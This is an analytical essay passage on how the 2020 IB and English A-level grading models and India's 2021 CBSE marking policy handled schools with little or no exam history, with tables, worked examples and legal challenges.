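| | Provisional, July | Final |
|---|---|---|
| Diploma and retake candidates with a result | 85,664 | 88,158 |
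| Average diploma score | 29.92 | 31.34 |
| Pass rate | 79.10% | 85.18% |
| Candidates with 40 points or more | 6,366 | 9,699 |
| Candidates with 45 points | 141 | 339 |
| Average subject grade, all candidates | 4.67 | 4.95 |

The final average includes about 2,500 more candidates than the earlier one, presumably because their results were late, but this makes little difference to the estimated gain. If these candidates scored the same as everyone else, the others gained 1.42 points on average. If the late candidates averaged only 24 points, the others gained 1.63, and if they averaged 38, the gain was 1.23. The average subject grade among diploma candidates rose by 0.28, or about 1.7 points over six subjects, which suggests that the late candidates scored well below average and that the true gain was nearer the top of this range.

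The late candidates also account for part of the rise in diplomas, from 67,763 to 75,093. Even if all of them passed, at least 4,800 students who had failed in July must have received diplomas later.

The final figures also include ordinary re-marks, but these seem to have made little difference. The August rule hardly applied to the arts, where music was the only exam the IB had cancelled, and the average arts grade rose by only 0.02. The average grade rose by 0.40 in mathematics, 0.38 in the sciences and 0.15 in language acquisition. Nearly all of the increase outside the arts therefore came from the adjustment.

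None of this shows how many July grades were wrong. A student's coursework grade may be higher than their July grade because the model was too harsh, or because students usually do better in that coursework than in the exam and the model correctly allowed for that. Either explanation fits the large increases in mathematics and the sciences. Without an exam, there was nothing to compare the grades with, and the IB excluded the May 2020 results from the data it uses to maintain standards from year to year.

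For some students the increase came too late. The Danish ministry responsible for universities, Uddannelses- og Forskningsministeriet (2020), told a parliamentary committee in September that the revised grades would not reopen the July admissions round and would count only for later applications, such as for vacant places or the winter intake. The minister believed that most Danish IB schools had asked for a review. The state subsidises these schools, but Denmark's education ministry had no legal power over the calculation because the IB controls its own grading.

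### Who could lose from the pooled formula

Privacy International's *International Baccalaureate grade-predicting algorithm reinforces historical inequalities* states the harm as fact in its title. The published results are not enough to establish this for schools with no history, because the final bulletin breaks results down by subject and gives diplomas by region but does not separate new schools from established ones.

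The best-known reason to expect harm is that so many candidates in the worldwide pool were in the Americas. The United States alone had 89,100 candidates, or 52% of the world total, so American teachers' habits could have dominated the formula in many subjects. They would have had much less influence in subjects such as Norwegian or Thai literature, where few candidates are likely to have been at American schools.

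Applying the loss rule to a region requires knowing the region's coverage and the pooled formula's error at its new schools. The worldwide totals don't show where the number of schools was growing, but the final bulletin also gives school counts by region, which provide some evidence on coverage.

| | Americas | Africa, Europe and Middle East | Asia-Pacific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schools, May 2019 | 1,483 | 964 | 481 |
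| Schools, May 2020 | 1,520 | 993 | 507 |
| Net increase | 37 (2.5%) | 29 (3.0%) | 26 (5.4%) |
| Candidates per school, 2020 | 74 | 38 | 41 |
| Diplomas, May 2019 | 27,906 | 24,626 | 15,048 |
| Diplomas, July 2020 | 26,717 | 25,215 | 15,831 |
| Diplomas, final 2020 | 31,413 | 26,890 | 16,790 |

(The increases add up to 92 and not the usual 94, because this table has two more schools for 2019 than the bulletin's other count.)

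Relative to its size, Asia-Pacific was adding schools about twice as fast as the Americas. New schools were probably most common there, although these net figures leave out new schools that replaced departing ones. Schools outside the Americas were also about half as large on average. If the IB used the pool for schools with short records as well as those with none, having smaller schools would have increased these regions' reliance on it. Worldwide, 962 schools, almost a third, had 20 candidates or fewer in all subjects combined.

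So coverage was probably lower in Asia-Pacific, and any error in the pooled formula would have affected a larger share of students there, whether it raised or lowered their grades.

The direction depends on how predicted grades and coursework relate to exam marks at the new schools in each region. The bulletins contain final grades but no predicted grades or coursework marks, so nobody can work out either relationship from them.

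Regional results are only weak evidence of who lost, mainly because they cover all schools, and the great majority had records of their own. In July the Americas received 4% fewer diplomas than in 2019, although the region had 2% more candidates. In the other two regions diplomas grew about as fast as candidates. If the pool had favoured the Americas at the expense of everyone else, one might have expected the reverse. But the fall in the Americas was 1,189 diplomas, and if enough of the 2,500 late results came from there, they could explain all of it.

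The harm would barely show in regional averages in any case. Suppose 5% of a region's diploma candidates were at new schools and each lost 2 points, roughly the effect of a half-grade error in the correction for teachers' predictions. The region's average would fall by 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 points, which is less than the uncertainty from the late results. Yet each of those students could miss out on a university place because of the 2 lost points.

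### Strong students at new schools

A pooled formula can also disadvantage students in a way that doesn't depend on regional habits. Predicted grades and coursework are noisy evidence of how a student would do in an exam, and a formula fitted to noisy evidence moves each estimate part of the way towards the pool's average, much as shrinkage does. If most students at a school really are well above average, their estimates will be too low as a group.

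According to Lough, the average subject grade in July was 5.50 in the United Kingdom and 4.67 worldwide, a difference of 0.83. If students at a new school would have averaged 5.50 in the exams, and the formula moved their estimates a fifth of the way to the world average, they would lose 0.2 × 0.83 ≈ 0.17 of a grade per subject, or about 1 diploma point over six subjects. Students at a new school equally far below the world average would gain about a point. The one-fifth is an invented figure for illustration, and the IB could have offset some of the effect by choosing grade boundaries that restored the usual spread of grades.

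An established school had some protection from this that a new school lacked, because its past results would show that its students regularly did better than the pooled formula predicted. This gives some support to critics who feared that strong students would suffer because of other people's results, even if the IB used only relationships between marks, as it maintained. It also suggests that strong students at new schools in any region were most at risk, while weaker new schools probably benefited.

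The IB could investigate whether this happened in 2020. Once a school that was new in 2020 had held exams, the IB could use the results to work out what the school's adjustment should have been, and compare that with the adjustment from the pool. The 2021 session could supply only part of the evidence. In May 2021, 104,275 of the 170,660 students took a route without exams and 65,576 sat exams (International Baccalaureate, 2021), and the schools that managed to hold exams may not have been typical. Until somebody makes this comparison, a disparate impact from the pooled formula is plausible, but the published results do not measure it.

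### The Norwegian draft decision

The most serious official challenge came from Norway's data protection authority, Datatilsynet, after students complained to it. Grades are personal data, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, also applies in Norway. The authority first asked the IB for details of the model. According to Privacy International, it also asked the IB to confirm that it complied with seven named aspects of the GDPR, and the IB declined requests to publish the model.

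In early August 2020 the authority sent the IB a draft decision. According to a passage quoted in the newsletter Privacy Kit, the authority believed that the IB had processed personal data unfairly and that the year's grades were inaccurate. Asher-Schapiro reported that it planned to order new grades that did not use "school context" or "historical data". The IB had until 21 August to object.

The legal case is set out most fully by Cyndecka, in *A dystopian story about COVID-19, Artificial Intelligence setting grades and the GDPR*. Cyndecka, an associate professor of law at the University of Bergen, argues that the IB broke three of the regulation's principles:

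- **Fairness.** The IB did not explain how it weighted the three inputs, it judged students partly on other people's results, and the final grades were unexpectedly far from the predictions.
- **Transparency.** An organisation should not surprise people later with how it has used their data. The reaction to the results suggests that students neither expected nor understood the model.
- **Accuracy.** The EU's highest court has held that this principle covers the assessment of academic work. The regulation's preamble also calls for appropriate statistical procedures that keep the risk of error low and prevent discriminatory effects.

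Cyndecka also considers the rule against important decisions "based solely" on automated processing. Teachers had supplied predicted grades, but she argues that this human input does not make the decision human if a formula then calculates the result.

The transparency argument looks the strongest. Two teachers had to work out the formula from their own students' marks, and they still could not tell how the IB had treated schools with no history. The accuracy argument is harder to assess, because a grade that replaces a cancelled exam can't be checked against a real result. Calling such a grade inaccurate is therefore a criticism of the method. A masking test on earlier years would have been relevant evidence.

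The complaint that grades depended on other people's results is stronger against the pooled formula than against the ordinary school factor. An established school's adjustment was based on its earlier students, who in many cases had the same teachers, while a new school's was based on students and teachers at other schools.

The order the authority had in mind would not necessarily have helped these students. If the IB had removed only the school context, it would have had to treat every school like a new one and apply the same adjustment to all. If it had also removed historical data, it could not have used the pooled formula, which it had fitted to past results. It would then have had to base grades on coursework and predictions, using a rule not estimated from earlier exams. The August adjustment moved partly in that direction, but it kept the July grade wherever that was higher.

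### The dispute over jurisdiction and the students' claim

The IB's lawyers denied any infringement and also argued that Norway had no authority to investigate. Mishcon de Reya's *Will ICO have to investigate the International Baccalaureate algorithm?* (2020) explains that the second argument depended on which IB office was responsible for the grades. The IB is based in Switzerland, outside the area where the GDPR applies. If the Swiss office was responsible, the authority in each country with affected students could act. But the lawyers pointed to the IB's operations in the United Kingdom, where it has an office in Cardiff. If that office was responsible, the British regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, should take the lead.

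This mattered to students elsewhere too. In theory a Norwegian order would cover only students in Norway, who made up 863 of the 170,335 candidates. Information Rights and Wrongs' *Ofqual and the International Baccalaureate* (2020) argues that the IB could hardly have regraded them alone, since it had used everyone else's data in the same way and other European regulators would have had to look into it. The same post adds that the IB had apparently submitted its model to Ofqual, England's exam regulator, before using it. (The two accounts are not independent, because the author of the post had also written about the case for Mishcon de Reya, a London law firm.)

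On 28 August it was still unclear whether the Norwegian authority would accept the August adjustment as sufficient. The British regulator said only that it was in contact with the IB and its Norwegian colleagues.

By then Mishcon de Reya was talking to students about a separate claim. In Tes' *Legal challenge possible over IB results*, Mr Baines, who explained the claim's legal reasoning, pointed to the GDPR's requirements of fairness and transparency. He contrasted the IB, which had adjusted its results but kept the model, with England, which had largely abandoned its calculated A-level grades. The firm announced on 14 December that it was acting for a group of students and parents, according to Tes' *Lawyers challenge International Baccalaureate results* (2020). These accounts from 2020 leave both the Norwegian case and the students' claim unresolved, so they don't establish that the model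 was unlawful.

### Predicted grades since 2020

The International Baccalaureate now gives each school a distribution of predicted grades. This tries to deal with generous predictions before they enter the calculation, rather than afterwards through a school factor. Its guidance also keeps a route without exams for students who can't sit them, for example because of a school closure or quarantine.

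A school may exceed its distribution if it has unusually strong students or its circumstances have changed. The IB may then ask for evidence on a sample of students, and the school has five working days to send three pieces of work for each student, the tasks set, and the teacher's record of marks. An examiner compares the work with the IB's published grade descriptions and supports the teacher's prediction where reasonable. The IB can also query predictions that stay within the distribution if the coursework suggests that the current students are weaker than earlier ones and the school has not lowered its predictions.

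The guidance makes no provision for new schools, so the IB might give them a distribution pooled from other schools. The 2020 problem would then recur at an earlier stage, because teachers with strong students would have to justify exceeding a limit based on other schools' results. But the evidence check could work as well at a new school as at an old one, since the examiner reads the students' own work and doesn't need the school's history.

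## England's 2020 A levels: small classes kept their teachers' grades

England also cancelled its exams in the spring of 2020, and the exam regulator, Ofqual, calculated grades partly from each school's past results. Where a school had few or no past results, Ofqual used the grades the students' teachers had proposed, whereas the IB used a formula based on pooled data from other schools. Teachers' grades were generous on average, so Ofqual's rule mostly helped the students it covered, and any harm fell on the other students.

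A levels are the exams that most university applicants in England take at 18, usually in three subjects. Grades run from A* to E, with U for a fail. In 2020 schools submitted a grade and a class rank for every student in every subject. The grade was the one the student would most likely have achieved. Its official name was the "centre assessment grade", but it is called the teacher's grade below.

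Ofqual's technical report from that August, *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications*, explains why Ofqual did not simply award the teachers' grades. Those grades would have raised the share at A or above from 25.2% in 2019 to 37.7%, when a typical yearly change is about one percentage point. Nearly all the teachers Ofqual interviewed had in effect predicted how a student would do on a good day. Research suggested that teachers rank students more accurately than they grade them, so Ofqual kept the teachers' rankings and determined the grades another way.

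### From a school's past results to a student's grade

The model calculated how many of each grade a school could have in a subject, then assigned them to students in rank order. Ofqual gives the example of a school with 35 students in a subject. Over the previous three years, 42.7% of the school's students in that subject had got a B or better.

The next step adjusts this figure for the strength of the current class, measured by GCSEs, the exams taken at 16. A national table shows how students with similar GCSE results had done in the subject: 94.5% of those in the top tenth got a B or better, but only 4.1% of those in the bottom tenth. Judging by this table, 38.3% of the school's past students should have got a B or better, and 43.7% of the current class should. The current class is therefore 5.4 points stronger, and the model adds most of that difference to the school's record:

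predicted share = past share + r × (expected share now − expected share in the past)

= 42.7 + 0.89 × (43.7 − 38.3) = 47.5%

The r is the rule for missing GCSE results, explained below. 47.5% of 35 students rounds to 17, so the top 17 in the ranking get a B or better. The same calculation at the other grades gives the first three students an A*, the next five an A and the nine after that a B. Exam boards then adjusted the grade cut-offs nationally to bring each subject's results near a national prediction, so students close to a boundary could move to a different grade.

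This calculation does not use the teacher's grade. If no student at a school had got an A* in the subject for three years, and the new class had similar GCSE results, the model predicted no A* there, however good the top student was. It could also require a fail, as in Ofqual's example, where the student ranked 35th gets a U whatever grade the teacher proposed. Nationally, teachers expected 99.7% of entries to pass and the model passed 98.2%, a difference of roughly 11,000 entries.

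### When GCSE results were missing

Some students had no usable GCSE record. They had taken other exams at 16, or had fewer than three results, or were older than 18, or the exam boards could not match them to their records. The value of r sets how far the model trusts the GCSE adjustment in spite of these gaps:

r = the smaller of (past students with GCSE data ÷ all past students) and (current students with GCSE data ÷ all current students)

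In the example, 31 of the 35 current students (89%) had GCSE data. The share for past students was higher, so r is 0.89. If nobody had GCSE data, r would be 0 and the class would get the school's past results unchanged. The default is therefore to treat a new class as exactly as strong as earlier ones.

This seems a sensible default, because it is wrong only when the intake has changed. Suppose a college's students with GCSE data are 10 points stronger at grade B than their predecessors, but only 60% of the class have such data. The model adds 6 points instead of 10. If the other students are also 10 points stronger, the class is 4 points short, or two students in a class of 50. A college whose intake had weakened by 10 points would gain 4 points. Because r is the smaller of the two shares, complete records this year do not help a college whose older records are incomplete.

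Among the 18-year-olds in Ofqual's equality analysis, GCSE data were missing for 5% of entries by female students and 7.5% of entries by male students. Coverage was above 90% in every recorded ethnic group. So this rule probably did little harm to any large group, although colleges with many adult students may have relied on it much more.

### The small-class rule

Ofqual set two thresholds, 5 and 15, for classes with little data. Below 5, students got their teachers' grades. Above 15, the model alone determined how many of each grade a class received. In between, the class got a blend of the teachers' and the model's grade distributions, with the weight on the teachers' grades falling linearly from 100% at 5 to 0% at 15.

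These thresholds are easy to mistake for class sizes. Ofqual applied them to the harmonic mean of this year's entry and the total number of past students in the model's data:

entry size = 2 ÷ (1 ÷ this year's entry + 1 ÷ past entries)

weight on teachers' grades = (15 − entry size) ÷ 10, for entry sizes from 5 to 15

The harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of the two numbers, so a class counts as large only if it has both many students and a long record.

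| This year's entry | Past entries, three years | Entry size | Weight on teachers' grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 4.8 | 100% |
| 4 | 12 | 6 | 90% |
| 30 | 5 | 8.6 | 64% |
| 30 | 90 | 45 | 0% |
| 30 | none | 0 | 100% |

If a school entered the same number of students every year, its entry size was one and a half times its class size. At such a school, a class of three or fewer got its teachers' grades, a class of ten or more got the model's grades, and a class of four to nine got a blend of the two.

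In an invented example, a teacher gives a student an A. In a class of 4 with 6 past students, the student keeps the A. In a class of 30 with 90 past students, the teacher gives the top nine students an A or A* and ranks this student eighth. If the school's adjusted record predicts that 20% will get an A or above, only the top six do, and this student gets a B. If the class of 30 were at a school with no past results, the student would keep the A.

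### Why Ofqual chose these rules

Ofqual's general reason was that no statistical model can reliably predict grades for a handful of students. The threshold of 5 comes from a technical note in which Mike Cresswell considered when an exam board could be 95% confident that a difference between teachers' grades and the model's grades was more than chance. If each teacher's grade were equally likely to be higher or lower than the model's, all the grades in a class of five would differ in the same direction one time in 16, or 6.25%, which is above the 5% that the test allows. With six students the figure is about 3%.

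This shows that nobody could prove the teacher of one small class was generous, but it does not show that the teacher's grades were accurate. Ofqual had good evidence that teachers' grades were too high across all classes taken together. The argument also concerns the number of students being graded, while the rule uses the harmonic mean. As a result, a class that had four students every year was partly subject to the model, even though the test could never have found bias in a class that small.

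Ofqual considered a smoother formula, which would have given the teachers' grades a weight of 6 ÷ (entry size + 6). It works like shrinkage, but moves a class towards its teachers' grades instead of a pooled average. The weight never reaches zero, and is still 12% at an entry size of 45. Ofqual wanted larger classes to depend on the statistics alone, and the straight line achieved that without a sudden jump.

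For schools with no past results in a subject, Ofqual considered substituting the national grade distribution, or one modelled on similar schools. It rejected both because a school with a single past student would have received its teachers' grades, while a school with none would have received an average. That is a good argument for consistency, but it does not show that teachers' grades were more accurate. In the 2019 data that Ofqual used for planning, 6.6% of A-level classes, accounting for 2% of entries (about 14,700), had no past results.

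Ofqual tested the model on 2019 results. In 51 of 55 subjects, more than 90% of predictions for classes of at least ten were within one grade of the actual result, assuming that teachers had ranked students correctly. Ofqual had no comparable past data on teachers' grades, so it could not test the fallback in the same way.

### Which subjects gained

Applied to 2019 data, the rules would have given about 5% of A-level entries their teachers' grades outright and about another 15% a blend. These entries were concentrated in certain subjects. The table shows the share of schools and colleges under each rule in 2020, and how far results at A or above exceeded the national prediction for the subject.

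| Subject | Teachers' grades | Blend | Model only | A or above, compared with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latin | 72% | 25% | 3% | +19.7 points |
| German | 70% | 28% | 2% | +15.8 points |
| Music | 69% | 28% | 3% | +17.5 points |
| French | 51% | 40% | 9% | +10.1 points |
| Physics | 17% | 38% | 46% | +1.7 points |
| Mathematics | 9% | 20% | 71% | +0.4 points |
| Psychology | 8% | 20% | 71% | +0.5 points |

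Ofqual had expected a similar but much smaller effect. Its simulations assumed that teachers would put 30% of students one grade too high, which gave an excess at A or above of 5.0 points in German, 4.4 in Latin and 4.1 in music. The actual figures were three to four times as large.

The clearest evidence that the rule caused the difference comes from students who took both mathematics and further mathematics, a harder course with far more small classes. In 2019, 73.3% of them got a higher grade in mathematics and 0.2% got a higher grade in further mathematics. In 2020, those figures were 57.4% and 3.1%. Because each comparison is between two grades of the same student, differences between types of school can't explain the change.

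### Which schools gained

The main news on results day was that top grades had risen most at independent (fee-paying) schools. Ofqual's figures cover the calculated grades, before the government's reversal, at schools with entries in every year from 2018 to 2020.

| | A or above, 2019 | A or above, 2020 | Change in points | C or above, change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent schools | 43.9% | 48.6% | +4.7 | +2.3 |
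| Comprehensives | 19.8% | 21.8% | +2.0 | +2.5 |
| Academies | 23.6% | 25.3% | +1.7 | +1.9 |
| Selective state schools | 36.0% | 37.2% | +1.2 | +0.2 |
| Sixth-form and further education colleges | 20.5% | 20.8% | +0.3 | +0.3 |

The small-class rule explains part of this pattern. Channel 4 News' *Did England exam system favour private schools* reports estimates that the average A-level subject had 9.4 students at independent schools, 11 at state schools run by local authorities and 33 at colleges. A college class of 33 with a normal record got nothing from the rule, and colleges gained almost nothing. The Sixth Form Colleges Association had warned that most of its members reported problems with their results (Carr, 2020, *A level results 2020*).

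But average class sizes of 9.4 and 11 are too close to easily explain why independent schools gained more than twice as many points as comprehensives. Averages hide the spread, so independent schools may have had many more very small classes, especially if they entered more students for subjects such as Latin and music. Another cause is the usual level of a school's grades. In discussing the following year's results, Ofqual (2021) pointed out that grades at independent schools cluster near the top, so a uniform rise across all schools adds top grades there but lifts grades lower down the scale at other schools. The last column of the table supports this, because comprehensives gained slightly more than independent schools at C or above.

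Clustering alone does not explain the rise either, because selective state schools also had many students near the top, yet their share of top grades rose by only 1.2 points. Clustering affects where a rise appears, but the main cause of the rise in 2020 was probably teachers' grades in small classes. The size of the change also depends on the base year. Independent schools had a poor 2019, and compared with 2018 their gain was 2.8 points, while colleges were down 0.8 points.

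Regional differences were small. The share of grades at A or above rose in every region of England, by between 1.8 and 3.4 points.

### Students the rule did not reach

Ofqual knew before it saw any results that generous grades in small classes would push up the national figures. It considered holding each subject to its national prediction, which would have meant lowering grades in larger classes to compensate, but chose to let the results rise. It reasoned that this protected students in larger classes from an *absolute* disadvantage, although it could not remove their *relative* disadvantage.

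FFT Education Datalab's *A level results 2020* (2020) explains that teachers' grades from small and no-history classes entered the calculation before exam boards compared it with the national target. If the boards had then enforced the target in full, students in larger classes would have received lower grades to compensate. The excess of nearly 16 points in German suggests that the boards did not enforce it in full.

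Students in larger classes were still at a relative disadvantage. Suppose two students would both have got a B in the exam, and their teachers both proposed an A. The student in the small class gets an A and the one in the large class gets a B. The second student's grade is correct, with a signed error of zero, but if both apply for the last place on a university course, the first student gets it because their class was small. A generous fallback can therefore harm people whose estimates are accurate when they compete with the people it covers. An auditor who checked only the larger classes' grades against the truth would miss this harm.

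Many students in larger classes also felt worse off in absolute terms, because they compared their results with their teachers' grades. The calculated grade was lower than the teacher's in 39% of all entries and higher in 2%, and some of the teachers' grades that were changed had no doubt been right.

Ofqual did not consider a third response, which was to lower grades in small classes by the amount that teachers were too generous on average. This would have narrowed the gap between small and large classes, but it would have penalised students whose teachers had been strict, much as the IB's pooled formula could penalise a new school with cautious teachers.

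### What the equality analysis could detect

Ofqual concluded that there was no evidence of bias in the grading. It compared gaps between groups of students in 2020 with those in 2018 and 2019, and most had barely changed. At A or above, the gap between students from the richest and poorest third of neighbourhoods was 7.8 points in 2018, 7.6 in 2019 and 7.3 in 2020. The gap between students who were and were not eligible for free school meals was 6.8 points in 2018, 6.1 in 2019 and 7.1 in 2020. In a model that controlled for several characteristics at once, the one notable change was that male students lost a small advantage over similar female students.

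This is fairly good evidence that the system as a whole did not widen the gaps between rich and poor students, but much weaker evidence about the fallback rules. The analysis left out any class without entries in all three years, so it excluded the schools with no history. The model with several controls covered only the ten most popular of the 30 subjects analysed, where small classes are rarest. Neither part of the analysis compared small classes with large ones, or independent schools with state schools. Background data were also missing for about 16% of entries.

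The day after the results, Tes' *Ofqual missed A-level private school bonus* (2020) reported that Ofqual had not considered the model's built-in advantage for private schools. The technical report is consistent with that. Ofqual had discussed the advantage of small classes at length, but its equality analysis did not examine which schools had them.

### The reversal of 17 August and later reviews

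On 17 August 2020, four days after the results came out, the government and Ofqual stopped treating the calculated grades as final. Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) records that each student received the teacher's grade or the calculated grade, whichever was higher. This guaranteed every student at least the teacher's grade, which the fallback rule had already given to small classes, so the change benefited students in larger classes but not those who already had their teachers' grades.

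The reversal also helps to separate the effect of the small-class rule from other causes, because class size no longer determined who could receive a teacher's grade. Independent schools still had the biggest percentage-point rise in top grades. According to Schools Week's *Private schools got biggest top A-levels boost after grade U-turn* (2020), their share of grades at A or above rose by 16.6 points from 2019 to 60.9%, while the share at state schools rose by 12.7 points to 35.7%. Tes' *Private schools open gap despite U-turn* gives the rise in A* grades as about 11 points at independent schools, 6 at state schools and 4 at colleges. Much of independent schools' advantage in top grades therefore did not depend on the small-class rule. Relative to their 2019 share of grades at A or above, state schools gained more, rising by 55% compared with 37% at independent schools.

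Ofqual's later study *Grading gaps in summer 2020* examined whether students with particular characteristics were more likely to have a teacher's grade that differed from the calculated one. *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020*, also by Ofqual, found that average grades rose most at schools with lower past results, probably because students at high-performing schools were already near the maximum. The same generous grades therefore favoured independent schools when measured by the share of top grades, but lower-attaining schools when measured by the average grade.

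## India's 2021 school results: averages for schools with no record

India's Central Board of Secondary Education (CBSE) sets exams for its affiliated schools at the end of Class 10, when students are about 16, and Class 12, the last year of school. In 2021 it cancelled the exams for both classes because of the pandemic. Schools marked their own students instead, and the board kept each school's averages close to its past exam results. New schools had no past results, so the board used averages from other schools.

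The International Baccalaureate said its pooled formula used only the relationships between marks from other schools' data. CBSE's fallback was blunter because it used other schools' level of achievement, as if a new school's students were about as good as students elsewhere.

### How schools calculated the marks

About 1.45 million candidates had registered for the Class 12 exams. CBSE's *Short Affidavit on Behalf of Central Board of Secondary Education* (2021), filed with the Supreme Court in June, includes the full policy for marking them. In a subject where the written exam carries 80 of the 100 marks, the school rebuilt those 80 from three sources:

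- 24 marks from the Class 10 board exams, using the student's average in the best three of five main subjects
- 24 marks from the school's own Class 11 final exam in the subject
- 32 marks from tests the school had set during Class 12

The other 20 marks came from practical work and internal assessment, as usual.

Of the three sources, only the Class 10 exams had been the same for students at different schools. Each school had set and marked its own Class 11 and 12 papers, so the board considered those marks not comparable between schools. At each school, a committee of five teachers, two of them from neighbouring schools, therefore had to scale the marks up or down until the school's averages fitted its record.

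The committee could not change the Class 10 marks, so students who had improved since then could lose more marks. Suppose two students both have 68 of the 80 marks. One has 22 from Class 10 and 46 from the later years, and the other has 16 and 52. If the committee cuts the later marks by 15%, the first student ends with 61.1 and the second with 60.2.

### The best year as a cap

Each school's reference year was the one with its highest overall average out of the previous three. In the policy's example, a school averaged 72%, 74% and 71%, so it had to use the year with 74%. The school's average in each subject could differ from that subject's average in the reference year by at most 5 marks, and its average over all subjects could exceed the reference year's by at most 2. A school that had averaged 62 in mathematics and 66 overall could award an average of 57 to 67 in mathematics, but no more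 than 68 overall. The spread of marks also had to resemble the reference year's.

The Class 10 rule was tighter. In an example from My Kolkata Edugraph, an Indian education news site, a school with a reference average of 78 in English had to keep its 2021 average between 76 and 80. Academics told the site that the rule would hurt the best students.

Taking the best year helps some schools much more than others. A school that averaged 60, 75 and 66 has a three-year mean of 67 and a cap of 77. A school that averaged 67 every year has the same mean but a cap of 69. The rule therefore favours schools whose results vary widely, which tend to be small. A new school gains little, because the average of a large pool hardly changes from year to year.

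The cap stayed the same even if a school's current students were stronger than those of the reference year. Sharma's *CBSE Class 12 Results* reproduces the board's reply to a school in this position, which was told to follow the policy "without any deviation". The share of students with 95 marks or more had to match the reference year exactly, so a school that had nobody above 95 that year had to mark down any student who reached 96. Ofqual's model could also rule out top grades in this way, but it adjusted for the strength of the current class.

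### What a school with no past results received

For a school entering Class 12 students for the first time, the policy required the board to supply the district, state and national averages from the previous three years. The highest of the three became the school's reference, even if there was enough data to use the district average.

Each average covered only schools in the same category, such as independent schools, government schools or a single national school chain. A new independent school in Delhi would be compared with other independent schools in its district, in Delhi and in India. A school that had moved to CBSE from another exam board could ask to use its own results under that board.

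The board does not seem to have applied this rule from the start. In Sharma's article, first-time schools that had received only the national average complained that it was "far below" their students' performance in Classes 10, 11 and 12. The board replied that it had now given them all three averages and that they could choose whichever suited them. *CBSE Class 10 Result Criteria Discussed in NPSC India Youtube Channel Webinar* (Tyagi, 2021) reports that the board's exam controller had offered new schools the same choice for Class 10 in May.

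The complaint is some evidence that the national average was too low for these schools, because the Class 10 marks came from a common exam. The evidence is not strong, because the Class 10 component used each student's best three subjects, which makes it higher than an ordinary average, and because schools with low marks had no reason to complain.

Established schools with gaps in their records had different fallbacks. If a school had added a subject since its reference year, it used its own average across all subjects from that year. The IB's rule would have used pooled data for the same school. If a subject had 10 students or fewer, the school did not have to match its past average in that subject, but those students still counted towards the overall cap. Generous marks in a small class therefore left less room for high marks in the school's other classes, whereas in England they did not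 reduce the marks available to other students.

### Narrow and wide pools

Suppose an independent school opens in a poor district with three other independent schools, whose averages are 54, 60 and 66. The district average is 60. Independent schools average 68 in the state and 71 in the country. The new school's students would have averaged 80 in the exams.

The table shows the overall averages that each pool would permit, from 5 marks below the reference to 2 above it. The last two columns show the smallest signed error the school could achieve within that range, first for this school and then for a weak new school whose students would have averaged 58. (All the figures are invented, and each subject has more than 10 students.)

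| Pool | Average | Permitted range | Error, strong school (80) | Error, weak school (58) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| District | 60 | 55 to 62 | −18 | 0 |
| State | 68 | 63 to 70 | −10 | +5 |
| Country | 71 | 66 to 73 | −7 | +8 |

The strong school loses marks with either average, but it loses 11 more with the district average than with the national one. The weak school can give accurate marks with the district average, but with the national one it has to give its students at least 8 marks too many, because the limits set a minimum as well as a maximum.

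An average of three schools also depends heavily on each of them. If the school averaging 54 closed, the district average would rise by 3 marks to 63, and the new school's cap would also rise by 3 marks. In a state pool of 300 schools, the same closure would raise the average by about 0.05. The policy sets no minimum pool size, and restricting the pool to one category must leave some districts with very few schools or none.

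Whether the district or national average is more accurate for a typical new school depends on how much schools within the district vary. Suppose their averages have a standard deviation of 8 marks. The mean of three schools is then typically off from the district's true level by about 8 ÷ √3 = 4.6 marks. The national average has almost no error of this kind, but it is off by the whole difference between the district and the country. The district average is therefore the better guess only if the district's true level is more than 4.6 marks from the national average. With 16 schools in the district, this threshold falls to 2 marks.

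The gap in the example is 11 marks, so the district average is probably the better guess for a new school with no other information, but it is the worst of the three for the strong school.

To improve accuracy, a board could use shrinkage to combine the district and state averages, giving the district average a weight of n / (n + k), where n is the number of schools in the district. If k were 3, the reference here would be 64, halfway between the two averages. This would probably suit typical schools better than either average alone, but the strong school would still lose 14 marks.

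### The objection to local averages

A district may have low results because its schools have been short of money or teachers for decades. Using its average for a new school passes that disadvantage on to students who may not have experienced it. The new school may even have opened because the existing ones were inadequate. Using a national average instead avoids penalizing students for their district's past results.

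A national average may describe the new school even less well than the district average does. If the new school draws its students and teachers from the district, they have probably been affected by the same shortages as other schools there, and marks based on a national average will be too high, which disadvantages other applicants for the same college places. A national average would be too low for most new schools in a rich district.

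CBSE's rule mostly resolves the objection, because a school never has to use a district average that is lower than the alternatives. But the rule tends to give marks that are too high. Weak new schools benefit, and a district average based on two or three schools can be the highest of the three averages by chance.

The rule still leaves schools in poor districts at a disadvantage. Suppose a second new school, just as strong as the first, opens in a district where independent schools average 82. Its cap is 84, so it can award the 80 its students deserve. The first school, in the poor district, has a cap of 73, so its students lose 7 marks because of where they live, even though both schools had the same choice under the rule.

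The board had better evidence about these schools than any of the three averages, because most of their Class 12 students had taken the common Class 10 exams two years earlier. The policy used those marks in each student's result but not in setting the school's reference. If the new school's students had done far better than the national average in Class 10, the board could have raised the school's cap, much as Ofqual did using GCSE results. That would have helped strong schools in poor districts without giving weak schools the same increase. It would not have worked for the 2021 Class 10 results, since those students had no earlier board exam.

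### The court challenges

The Supreme Court of India considered the Class 12 policy before schools had finished applying it. A lawyer for some of the people who had joined the case argued that the 2021 marks should not depend on "someone else's batch", according to Live Law (2021), a legal news site. On 22 June, in *Mamta Sharma versus Central Board of Secondary Education & Ors* (2021), two judges rejected this and the other objections. They deferred to the 13-member committee that had advised the board, and accepted that the policy would bring some parity between schools that marked differently.

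That is a reasonable argument for having a cap. Without one, a school could award whatever marks it liked, and honest schools would suffer. But the argument doesn't justify any particular cap for a school with no record, and the order doesn't discuss those schools.

An organisation called Justice for All challenged the Class 10 policy in the Delhi High Court. It argued that using district, state and national averages was "absolutely unreasonable, illogical and punitive" for students at first-time schools, as Money9's *HC seeks response from Centre, Delhi govt on CBSE policy* (2021) reports. The board replied that experts had designed the policy and that a school's results should not exceed its best from the past three years, according to Careers360's *Class 10th evaluation policy has been prepared keeping in mind fair evaluations*. This did not answer the objection about first-time schools,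 because they had no past results to use as a limit.

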